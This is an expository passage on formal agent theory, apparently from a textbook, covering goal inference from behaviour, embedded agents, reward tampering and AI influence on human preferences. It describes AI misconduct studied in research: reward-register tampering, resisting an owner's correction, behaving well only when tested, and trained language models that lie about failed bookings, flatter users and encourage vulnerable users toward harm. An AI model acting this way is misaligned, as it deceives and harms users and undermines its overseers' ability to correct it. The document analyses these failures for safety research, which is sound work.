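If a set of beliefs explains what a system does at one step, the Bayesian update of those beliefs explains what it does at the next, provided the class of policies allows *splicing*, which means following one policy until a particular history occurs and another from then on. A machine with little memory often can't do this, because it can't recognise that the history has occurred. A language-model agent that loses part of its history from its context has a similar limitation, so the updated beliefs may not explain its next step.

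### Looking inside the machine

A theorist who can see the machine's internal state has more evidence. Virgo and colleagues use an "interpretation map" to assign a belief to each internal state. They also choose a model of how the hidden state of the world changes and produces signals. The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever a signal moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to the new state is the Bayesian update of the belief assigned to the old one.

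Their machine that counts how many more heads than tails it has seen shows how much freedom this leaves the theorist. If the theorist assumes that the coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and that the two biases are equally likely at the start, each extra head doubles the odds on the first bias. A count of three then means the machine is 89% confident in that bias. The theorist could also assume biases of 9/10 and 1/10, in which case each extra head multiplies the odds by nine and the same count means 99.9% confidence. Both readings are consistent, because the belief updates correctly after every toss in each.

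Neither reading depends on where the signals come from. If a clock sends heads and tails alternately, we can still read the machine as reasoning consistently about a coin, even though there is no coin. Virgo and colleagues define readings this way on purpose, because someone can reason correctly from false beliefs.

Exact consistency is fragile, however, because it requires all the states that a machine might enter from a given state after a given signal to be assigned the same updated belief. If noise can take the machine from any state to any other, every state must be assigned the same belief, and only trivial interpretations are possible. By this standard, even a tiny chance of arbitrary memory errors would leave a computer with no meaningful beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate updating, which would suit real machines better.

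Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals to this account. By their definition, a theorist can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if its states carry consistent beliefs about the POMDP's hidden state and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. They check whether this description fits the machine's dynamics, which they assume the theorist already knows. They admit this is a strong assumption. Dennett's test instead compares how well different descriptions predict a system's behaviour. For Biehl and Virgo, the hidden state and the rewards need not exist outside the interpretation. Even a machine with no outputs can have consistent beliefs about a world that, under the interpretation, it influences.

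In Biehl and Virgo's approach, whether an interpretation of a machine as having certain goals and beliefs is consistent depends on the machine alone. Levine imagines someone wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room colder still. The thermostat hasn't changed, so if a theorist could consistently describe it before as wanting a warm room and believing that its output produces heat, they still can. The belief is now false and the goal goes unmet, but Biehl and Virgo don't require the belief to be true. In work on the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, researchers instead derive the system's model from its actual environment.

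### When behaviour reveals a world model

An agent that kept the room warm after such changes would have to know, in some sense, what its output does. Richens and Everitt turned this idea into a theorem, which Levine explains. They describe the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has its own mechanism, which sets its probabilities given the variables that directly affect it. An *intervention* replaces one variable's mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, switching on a smoke machine creates smoke without making a fire more likely.

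The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The experimenter knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly, but doesn't change the environmental variables that also affect it. There are no chains of consequences to plan through.
- The agent learns which intervention is in force before it responds. Some interventions hide part of what it would otherwise observe.
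- Under every intervention, the agent's *regret* is at most $\delta$. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected utility and the best achievable in the altered environment.

In almost all environments that meet these conditions and some technical ones, the experimenter can use the agent's choices to work out an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters for utility. The model's error goes to zero as $\delta$ does, and shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. If the agent has no regret, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities exactly.

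Levine illustrates the method with two medical treatments. To put numbers on it, suppose drug A cures 80% of patients of type 1 and none of type 2, while drug B cures only patients of type 2. The agent treats one patient at a time without seeing the type, and its utility is 1 for a cure. The experimenter sets the share of type 1 patients to $\alpha$, tells the agent, and watches its choice as $\alpha$ varies. If the agent switches from B to A at $\alpha = 3/7$, the two drugs must look equally good to it there. With $x$ for the cure rate of drug B,

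$$0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = x \times \tfrac{4}{7}, \qquad \text{so } x = 0.6.$$

The agent therefore acts as if drug B cures 60% of type 2 patients. An agent with regret up to 0.01 might switch anywhere between about 0.421 and 0.436, which would put $x$ between 58% and 62%. The general proof repeats this step, and each switching point gives one more equation for an unknown probability.

The theorem requires low regret in the real environment under many interventions, so it applies only to agents whose choices reflect the truth about that environment. The rewired thermostat fails this requirement. Levine also points out that the theorem doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. McGregor and colleagues accept a related limit, which is that their framework can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number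 of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs describe the same fact, but a system that stored only the square might take longer to answer a question about the biscuits, or make different mistakes.

Richens and Everitt's first theorem doesn't cover agents that act over many steps, because it excludes chains of consequences. In 2025 they and their colleagues proved a companion result for agents that pursue goals with several stages. Levine reports that if an agent can handle a large enough family of such goals, an algorithm can extract the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. For goals that chain $n$ sub-goals together, the error in these probabilities is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even for agents that usually fail.

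The cooling plant shows why long goals can be informative. Suppose an agent will run a normal plant fast 100 times, cooling it in between whenever necessary. Before it starts, it must commit to either "the plant heats up at most $k$ times" or "the plant heats up more than $k$ times". The plant heats up with probability 0.2 each time, so the expected number is 20. A good agent therefore chooses "more than $k$ times" when $k$ is low and switches to "at most $k$ times" when $k$ is about 20. An observer can infer the probability of 0.2 from where the agent switches. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when $k$ is close to 20. But the number of times the plant heats up has a standard deviation of 4, so only a very bad agent would choose "more than $k$ times" if $k$ is 40. With 10,000 runs, the standard deviation falls from 4% of the runs to 0.4%, which narrows the range of plausible mistakes.

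### Why both kinds of result can hold

These theorems are consistent with the claim that behaviour fits almost any goal. Richens and Everitt's experimenter can recover a model because the utility is known and the agent is good at maximising it. Without those assumptions, a theorist could still describe the agent as aiming to make exactly the choices it makes. Extra experiments alone don't explain why the results differ, since McGregor and colleagues already let the theorist know the system's response to every possible input, and news of an intervention is just another input.

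The drugs give a more realistic example. An agent that switches at 3/7 may want only to cure people and believe that drug A works better. But it may instead believe that each drug cures 70% of the patients it suits, and value the cure of a type 1 patient a third more. It then switches when

$$0.7 \times \tfrac{4}{3}\,\alpha = 0.7\,(1 - \alpha),$$

which again gives $\alpha = 3/7$. Changing the mix of patients can't separate these two agents, because only the product of cure rate and value affects their choices. In one case the agent has a mistaken or correct view of pharmacology, and in the other it discriminates between patients.

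An experimenter could try to tell them apart by making the two drugs equally effective and telling the agent so. An agent that cares equally about all patients would then switch at 1/2, while the discriminating one would still switch at 3/7. But this works only if the agent believes the experimenter, because an agent that cares equally about all patients but distrusts the experimenter would also keep switching at 3/7.

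Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They usually make the opposite assumption to Richens and Everitt's and take the environment as known. Even then, many different reward functions usually fit the behaviour. As Levine says, recovering both the goal and the model from behaviour alone is impossible in principle without further assumptions.

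### Checking what a trained system wants

Developers need not worry much about the stranger interpretations. A theorist has to know the sensor-following controller's rule already to describe it as aiming to follow that rule exactly, so the description predicts nothing new. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are more natural or useful. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits on a system's computation. Preferring short descriptions would also rule out many of the strange interpretations.

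It wouldn't remove the ambiguity that matters most for safety. High output from a healthy plant and an "ok" on the sensor are both short, natural goals, and the controller's behaviour fits both until it can cool only the sensor. A goal's past success in predicting a system's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about situations where a rival goal would lead to different behaviour. A tester has to think of the rival goal and build a situation in which the two goals predict different actions.

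Even an ambiguous test can reveal a problem. If clinical trials show that both drugs are equally effective, a hospital would expect its system to switch at 1/2. If the system switches at 3/7 instead, the hospital can infer that it has either a false belief or the wrong goal, and can keep it away from patients while finding out which. The remedy depends on the answer, because new data might correct a false belief about the drugs but would not change a preference for some patients.

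McGregor and colleagues start from the complete policy, and Richens and Everitt's method uses exact, unlimited queries. In practice, testers have much less information, because they see only a sample of actions in a small share of possible situations. Levine lists as an open problem how many sampled actions would be enough to recover a causal model to a given accuracy.

More samples don't help if the system can tell that it is being tested. The goals "keep output high" and "keep output high while someone is checking" lead to the same behaviour in every test that the system recognises. Richens and Everitt can safely tell their agent about each intervention because they assume its goal. Developers trying to discover the goal can't assume it, so they need tests that look like ordinary use, or evidence other than the system's behaviour. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the wider context might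 help to choose between interpretations that fit a machine equally well, for example if its designer intended one of them or evolution selected for it. For a trained system, the closest equivalent is a record of which behaviour the training rewarded. That record can't show which goal the controller has, because the plant was usually healthy in training when the sensor read "ok", so the same actions earned reward under either goal.

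## When the agent is part of the environment it acts on

So far we have assumed that the agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and observations. Under this assumption, the cooling plant can send the controller a misleading reading, but neither the plant nor the controller can change the controller's program, and no action can alter the source of the reward. In practice, the controller is an electronic device that may sit next to the plant, and an agent that runs commands on a computer may be able to edit the files that define it.

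### When the environment can reach the agent

In the original cycle, the agent's next internal state depended on the environment only through the observation, with probability $U(m' \mid m, a, o)$. If the agent is part of the environment, the environment's state can also act on it directly:

$$U(m' \mid m, a, o, x').$$

Suppose that heat damages the controller's memory, so that a hot plant turns a stored "hot" into "ok" with probability 0.1. When the plant heats up, the controller holds a false "ok" with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the shortest route to failure has probability 0.0038 instead of 0.002. A perfect sensor would rule out failure if the memory were intact, but with the damaged memory the shortest route still has probability 0.002.

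A modeller could treat this damage as a worse sensor. But if heat can also damage the program, the modeller has to include the program in $m$, because a fault might turn the sensor-following controller into one that runs the plant fast whatever the sensor reads. The agent can also change its own program, for example by editing its configuration file. That action changes $x$, and the new $x$ determines which program the agent runs next.

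The agent and environment together still form a Markov chain, so an engineer who knows all the probabilities can calculate the chance of failure. But the formula for a trajectory's probability no longer separates the designer's choices from the environment's contribution, because the environment may have changed the program since the designer chose it.

### Choosing only the first program

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) build a theory of agents that are part of their environment. They begin with an agent that has its own computer outside the environment. Next, they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can propose its next program but the environment determines what it will be. Finally, they let the environment do the agent's computing as well, so the agent can never have more time or memory than the environment provides.

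Separate actions and observations then drop out, because anything the agent does or perceives is a change in the bits that make it up. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's program and memory at step $t$. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t}) \big[\, \gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1}) \,\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_{t+1}$, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_{t+1}$ is the weight given to that step. The designer chooses only $\pi_1$, from programs up to a certain length. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, without this limit the best first program could be infinitely long, since the designer knows nothing yet about the environment. Later programs can be longer.

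One of their examples uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. The agent may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and the grid may disappear. The utility function does not have to appear anywhere inside the agent.

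This theory can compare designs that the standard model treats as identical. Suppose a second program for the cooling plant stores each reading three times and follows the majority. If heat corrupts each copy of "hot" independently with a probability of 10%, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The probability that a newly hot plant gets a false "ok" then falls from 19% to about 12.5%. In the standard model, nothing can damage the copies, so both programs have the same policy and value.

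Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that Orseau and Ring's definition of intelligence relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside. Orseau and Ring select whichever program scores highest, which avoids the question of how the agent should reason about itself. This outside view is right for an engineer choosing a controller for a plant, but less useful for an agent that has to plan from inside the world. The designer also needs to know $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring concede that we know far too little about it.

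### A reward the agent can overwrite

An agent may have a reason to change its reward signal, which is part of the environment. Suppose the controller now has a perfect sensor and reads its reward from a register, which normally shows 2 after a fast step, 1 after a slow step and 0 once the plant has failed. A third action, which works only while the plant has not failed, overwrites the register. The controller receives no reward during that step, but the register shows 2 at every later step, even if the plant fails.

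The Bellman recursion gives these values for each action when the plant is hot, assuming that the controller acts as well as possible afterwards:

| Steps left | Run fast | Run slow | Overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.90 | 4 |
| 5 | 8.19 | 8.37 | 8 |
| 6 | 9.53 | 10.01 | 10 |
| 7 | 11.01 | 11.70 | 12 |
| 10 | 16.40 | 17.36 | 18 |

With six steps or fewer left, the controller gains nothing by overwriting the register, so a tester who ran it for six steps would not see the problem. With seven or more left, its best policy is to overwrite the register, but only once the plant overheats, because running a normal plant fast already earns 2. The overwrite therefore happens when the owner most needs the controller to do its job, and afterwards the controller gains nothing by protecting the plant.

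This calculation applies to an agent that plans to maximise the signal. A system trained on the signal may have learned some other goal, or may never have discovered what the register does.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, for example by overwriting the register, or changes the feedback that trains that program. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program alone but gives it false information about the world, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. Neither term covers exploiting a badly written reward. A football-playing agent that keeps touching the ball for extra reward isn't tampering, because it leaves the reward process intact.

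They also point out that a standard MDP can't show whether tampering has occurred. Someone has to specify which part of the state is the reward function and which changes to it are legitimate. For example, a maintenance engineer who updates the register and a controller that overwrites it may change the same bits.

### Judging the future by the present goal

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its predictions with its current reward function. If $\theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at step $t$, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of $R(s_t; \theta_t)$ over future steps. With this remedy, an agent planning at step $k$ maximises the sum of $R(s_t; \theta_k)$ instead. The plant's controller would then evaluate overwriting the register by what the original register would have shown. Overwriting would lose the controller one step's earnings and gain it nothing later.

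*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) proves a general result for agents that can replace their own policy or utility function at any step. Its example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it make its utility function always return 1. If the program evaluates each future with the utility function it will have then, it makes the change, because no other action can score higher. But if it uses its current utility function and predicts how its future self will behave, it leaves the function alone, because after the change it would stop trying to win.

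The proof shows that switching to a program that would act worse by the agent's present utility function has a lower expected value than staying the same, so an optimal agent never makes that switch. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later proof also covers ties, so it shows that every optimal policy is safe in this sense, not just that a safe one exists.

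But "safe" here means good according to the original utility function, which may be wrong. Suppose a controller that always runs the plant fast has ten steps left, and the owner is about to install a reward function that will make it always run slow. Under the present function, continuing to run fast is worth 17.1 and accepting the correction is worth 10. The controller would therefore give up as much as 7.1 units of output to prevent the correction, for the same reason that it avoids corrupting its own goal.

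An agent can avoid this incentive if it uses its present reward function and plans as if it will control all its later actions. It then expects 17.1 whether or not the owner makes the correction, so it has no reason to resist. It also has no reason to avoid accidental damage to its program, because it ignores the fact that a damaged program would act differently. The 2016 paper treats this indifference as a fault, while the 2019 paper proposes nearly the same agent as a remedy. The choice depends on whether the designer worries more about accidents or about having specified the wrong goal. For a new system whose goal nobody has verified, a wrong goal seems the more serious worry.

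The 2019 paper compares several designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The reward function is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will actually receive | Makes both payments positive and collects everything |
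| Uses its present reward function and anticipates later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Tries to learn the function the user intended | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

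The choice of learning algorithm may determine which of these an engineer gets. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best actions later, may naturally ignore changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may anticipate them.

Each remedy works only under certain assumptions. If the agent uses its present reward function, that function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if other agents can read the function, because the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function will be later. If the agent anticipates changes to its reward function, those changes must not reveal anything about how the world will develop. Otherwise,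 the agent may alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

An agent that tries to learn the intended function can't change what the user intended, so its only incentive is to find out more. This incentive can still cause harm, for example if the agent interrogates the user. The designer has to specify how users with different intentions would behave, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from data. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that considers what the user would have chosen under a harmless policy avoids this problem, but may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

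### Rewards based on history or belief

Input tampering needs different remedies, because the reward function can be intact and still receive false information. In principle, a reward function that depends on the whole history can solve the problem by giving reward only as long as the agent follows a policy known to perform the task. But a designer who already had that policy could install it directly.

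A more practical proposal, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of from its raw observations. Suppose the plant's controller jams its sensor so that it always reads "ok", and then runs a normal plant fast. A reward for "ok" readings would make the jam worthwhile. But if the controller's world model includes the jam, the reading carries no information, so the probability it assigns to the plant being hot stays at 20%. A genuine "ok" would have reduced it to 2.7%. The controller therefore gains nothing from the jam if it is rewarded for a low probability that the plant is hot.

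For this to work, the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, and the reward function must decode the belief correctly. Decoding is easy if the belief is a list of three probabilities and very hard if it consists of the activations of a large neural network. Further training can also change the encoding. For example, a belief might consist of two numbers, the first being the probability that the plant is normal. If training swaps their order, the same reward function will give a high reward for a hot plant.

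### A model that has to fit inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast an agent inside its environment with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, affects it only through a controller and could in principle hold every detail of the game in mind. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store a complete description of the world. That description would have to include the agent, and therefore the description itself.

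An agent might know the world's laws and starting conditions exactly, if these are simple enough, but it would still be unable to work out most of their consequences. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not allow for it, because each hypothesis has to assign probabilities to observations before the agent can compare it with the evidence.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose someone has to map a road under construction, but the builders will see the map and build the road differently from what it shows, so no definite map can be right. Reflective oracles, one general solution for agents that model each other, randomise their answers in cases that would otherwise lead to a paradox, but this solution still assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power.

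Even choosing an action becomes harder to define. The Bellman recursion compares actions as though the agent could take any of them, but an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove which one it will take. The other actions then have probability zero, and the probability of any result given one of them is 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of what each choice would earn, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this earns more. If it found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing", it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's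 theorem, any statement with this property is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

A planner that treats its action as a free input, like the one for the cooling plant, takes the $10. The example is a serious problem for a theory of agents that reason by proving things about their own programs, but it is weak evidence that trained systems will make this mistake.

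Agents that reason about their future selves have a related problem. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents of the kind Orseau and Ring defined. In one model based on formal logic, an agent can put off an important task forever because every day it trusts its future self to do it. Requiring proof that the future self is reliable doesn't solve this, because an agent that trusts the output of its own proof system in this way becomes inconsistent.

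*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) places the agent inside the world but keeps it identifiable. The environment can simulate any algorithm, and the agent is an automaton whose inputs, outputs and internal state are parts of the environment's state. The environment's transition rule carries out the agent's updates and actions. The paper proves that the agent's capacity can't exceed the size of its internal state space. This is a modest result, since a machine with two internal states obviously can't distinguish three situations. But the limit follows from the agent being inside the environment, so the modeller doesn't have to assume it separately. Because this formulation keeps inputs and outputs, it is also easier to use than Orseau and Ring's for writing requirements about what an agent does.

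### Optimisation without a separate agent

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* drops the division between agent and environment. It defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it along the way. A program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate qualifies, because it still reaches the right answer if someone changes the estimate partway through. A tree also qualifies, because it grows back after losing branches, although no part of it optimises the rest. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

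The essay then covers how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, how clearly it divides into an optimiser and the thing it optimises, and whether a tiny change could give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase can recover if someone else moves the vase. But changing a few bits in the robot's memory can disable it or change its goal, and a tree has no comparable weak point.

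The definition works well for the cooling plant if the controller always runs it slow. The plant ends up normal whether it starts normal or hot, and it returns to normal if someone heats it. With the sensor-following controller, however, the plant eventually fails from every starting point, and only a repair or a new controller can prevent this. Over unlimited time, the definition therefore makes a broken plant the target. The essay suggests a finite time horizon to deal with a similar objection, that everything eventually decays. For a stochastic system, the modeller also has to specify how likely the system must be to reach the target.

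This approach suggests an experiment for a controller that has overwritten its reward register. An engineer can restore the register, heat the plant and see which of the two changes the controller corrects. Ashby proposed to find an animal's essential variables in a similar way, by observing which disturbances fade. The engineer doesn't have to decide beforehand where the agent ends and its environment begins. But the experiment reveals only the targets that the system approaches under the disturbances the engineer tries, and a target set can't represent degrees of success or an order of events.

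A review published with the essay accepts the definition but says that it is essentially the standard idea of an attractor and that it omits learning. An agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. Because the definition doesn't require this, a spreading disease and runaway global warming also count as optimising systems, although they call for very different precautions. The always-slow controller also optimises without learning, and would keep running a plant slow even if that made the plant overheat.

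## When the agent's actions change what people want

A controller that overwrites its reward register gets a high reward without doing its job. An agent whose reward depends on people's reactions can also raise it by changing the people. For example, a news app trained to maximise clicks can find better articles for its readers, or it can change the readers so that they click more. It can change them without tampering with any program, because showing someone an article is an ordinary action that also affects what they believe and want.

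The cooling plant's owner valued a fast step at 2 throughout. If the environment's state includes people, the agent's actions can change their beliefs, habits and preferences, just as they change the plant's temperature. An objective defined by those preferences then changes too.

### A reward function that depends on the person's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP:

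$$(S, \Theta, A, P, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how they would rate a transition, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule $P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ updates the outside world and the person's cognitive state together. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the rating the person would give a transition when in cognitive state $\theta$, even if the transition happens when they are in a different one. For example, someone who is sober can object to a friend handing them the car keys later, when they are drunk and asking for the keys.

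In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a believer at the next step, and if it doesn't, he is a sceptic. His ratings depend on which he is:

| Bob's state | Rating for showing nothing | Rating for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic, and the system maximises the sum of his ratings over ten steps, where each rating reflects his views at that step. If the system never shows him conspiracy theories, the total is 100. If it always does, he rates the first step −100 and each of the other nine 100, for a total of 800. The best policy therefore turns Bob into a believer and keeps him one, although the sceptical Bob would have given the same ten steps a total of −1,000.

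Enlarging the state, which in earlier sections often repaired an objective that left something out, doesn't help here because $\theta$ is already in the state. The designer still has to decide which version of Bob should rate each step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the ratings of every cognitive state the person could reach. Once the designer chooses a utility function over whole trajectories, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, with the history included in the state if necessary.

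The definition of $\theta$ is very broad. Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever a good learning method would infer from their feedback at the time, so it also reflects biases and tiredness. Bob the believer may have the same values as Bob the sceptic but also hold some false beliefs. A designer could model beliefs separately and use the ratings Bob would give if his beliefs were correct, but would then have to say which beliefs are correct.

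### Eight ways to choose who judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For Bob, starting as a sceptic with ten steps ahead, they give these results:

| Objective | Who rates each step | Best policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Always show | Rewards changes that make him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Always show | Ignores what he wanted earlier |
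| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Never show | Can lock in his starting views |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob as he would be at that step without the system | Never show | Can't help him develop further than he would alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, if his views develop as they would without the system | Never show | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, with no thought for later steps | Never show | Misses delayed harm |
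| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Needs the designer to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob he could become | Never show | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive for influence. Even with a single step, Bob ends up a believer who rates the step at 100 if he is shown a conspiracy theory, and a sceptic who rates it at 10 if he is shown nothing. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it. The model can then earn reward by persuading or flattering the rater.

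Under initial reward, later changes in Bob's opinions can't raise the score, but the system may still influence them. If Bob starts as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. The system can also turn people against the preferences it is satisfying. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. Under initial reward, the AI system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates each step at −10. The natural-shifts objective has the same result, because without the system Derek would have kept his ambition.

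A defender of real-time reward could accept the result for Bob because, if the ratings are right, the believer gains more than the sceptic loses. But this assumes that a rating of 100 means the same from both versions of Bob. If the sceptic could anticipate the calculation, he could rate the first conspiracy theory below −800, which would make conversion a bad choice over ten steps. The believer could then raise his own ratings, and so on without end.

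Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of a person opposes. Suppose that when calm, someone rates being left alone at 1 and being stirred up at 0, and when elated, they rate the same actions at 11 and 10. In both moods they would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps starting from calm, stirring them up twice and then stopping scores 0 + 10 + 11 = 21, while leaving them alone scores 3. The system gains by moving them into a mood in which they rate both actions higher.

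ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires every version of the person to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system has to choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. If the system could also show Bob a guide to checking sources, he would become a sceptic. The sceptic rates this at 12 and the believer at −90, and both prefer it to inaction, so the system could show him the guide. But every version that the system could bring about has a veto, including a believer who would exist only if the system created him.

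### What training finds

These calculations give the best policy, but training may not find it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training does find it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes, as when a recommender drives away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift may be present but hidden from a learner that optimises only its immediate results.

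In one experiment, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating now, but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training it did. The experiment then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The agents now often learned to cooperate, giving up present reward for future reward, although the reward function had not changed. Q-learning with no weight on the future also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move was usually the same as its previous one, so cooperating now appeared to cause the higher reward that came from having cooperated before.

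Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which any recommendations would change users. Population-based training made the recommender, a one-layer network, more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The result is therefore evidence about how the choice of training method can expose an incentive, not about how much real platforms change their readers. They also tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

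Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down. There were 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

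- *Therapy.* Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim success, or to talk users out of the trip.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
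- *Politics.* Users revealed an opinion in their question. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It performed no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because few test questions resemble a message from a vulnerable user.

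The remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples had little effect even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Only some of these results are about changing what people want. The therapy conversations last for a single exchange, and the model exploits desires that users already have. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the model's message affects the user's decision, and the user's experience affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic because the harmful choice always leads to a good experience. They ran no experiments with real users, and the models date from 2024.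 But the results count against relying on a short horizon for safety, because the harm appeared in conversations of only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to increase the harm much, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow changes in people's preferences.

In all four settings, users rewarded something harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that misalignment can also build up from benign material. In one of its experiments, the model trains continuously on feedback from simulated users, who play encouraging learners, praise a clear explanation and accept refusals without complaint. If benign feedback from real users can also lead to misalignment, a developer can't solve the problem just by finding and removing feedback from vulnerable people.

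### Loops without a reward for influence

A language model can also change people when nobody rewards it for doing so. Suppose people discuss an issue through a writing assistant that shifts every message by one point on a 100-point scale. In each round, a person's new opinion is 90% the average of the messages they read and 10% their original view. The average opinion then moves by 0.9 points in the first round, but each later round adds to the shift that the last one left behind. If $b$ is the assistant's bias and $\lambda$ the weight on other people's messages, the total shift approaches

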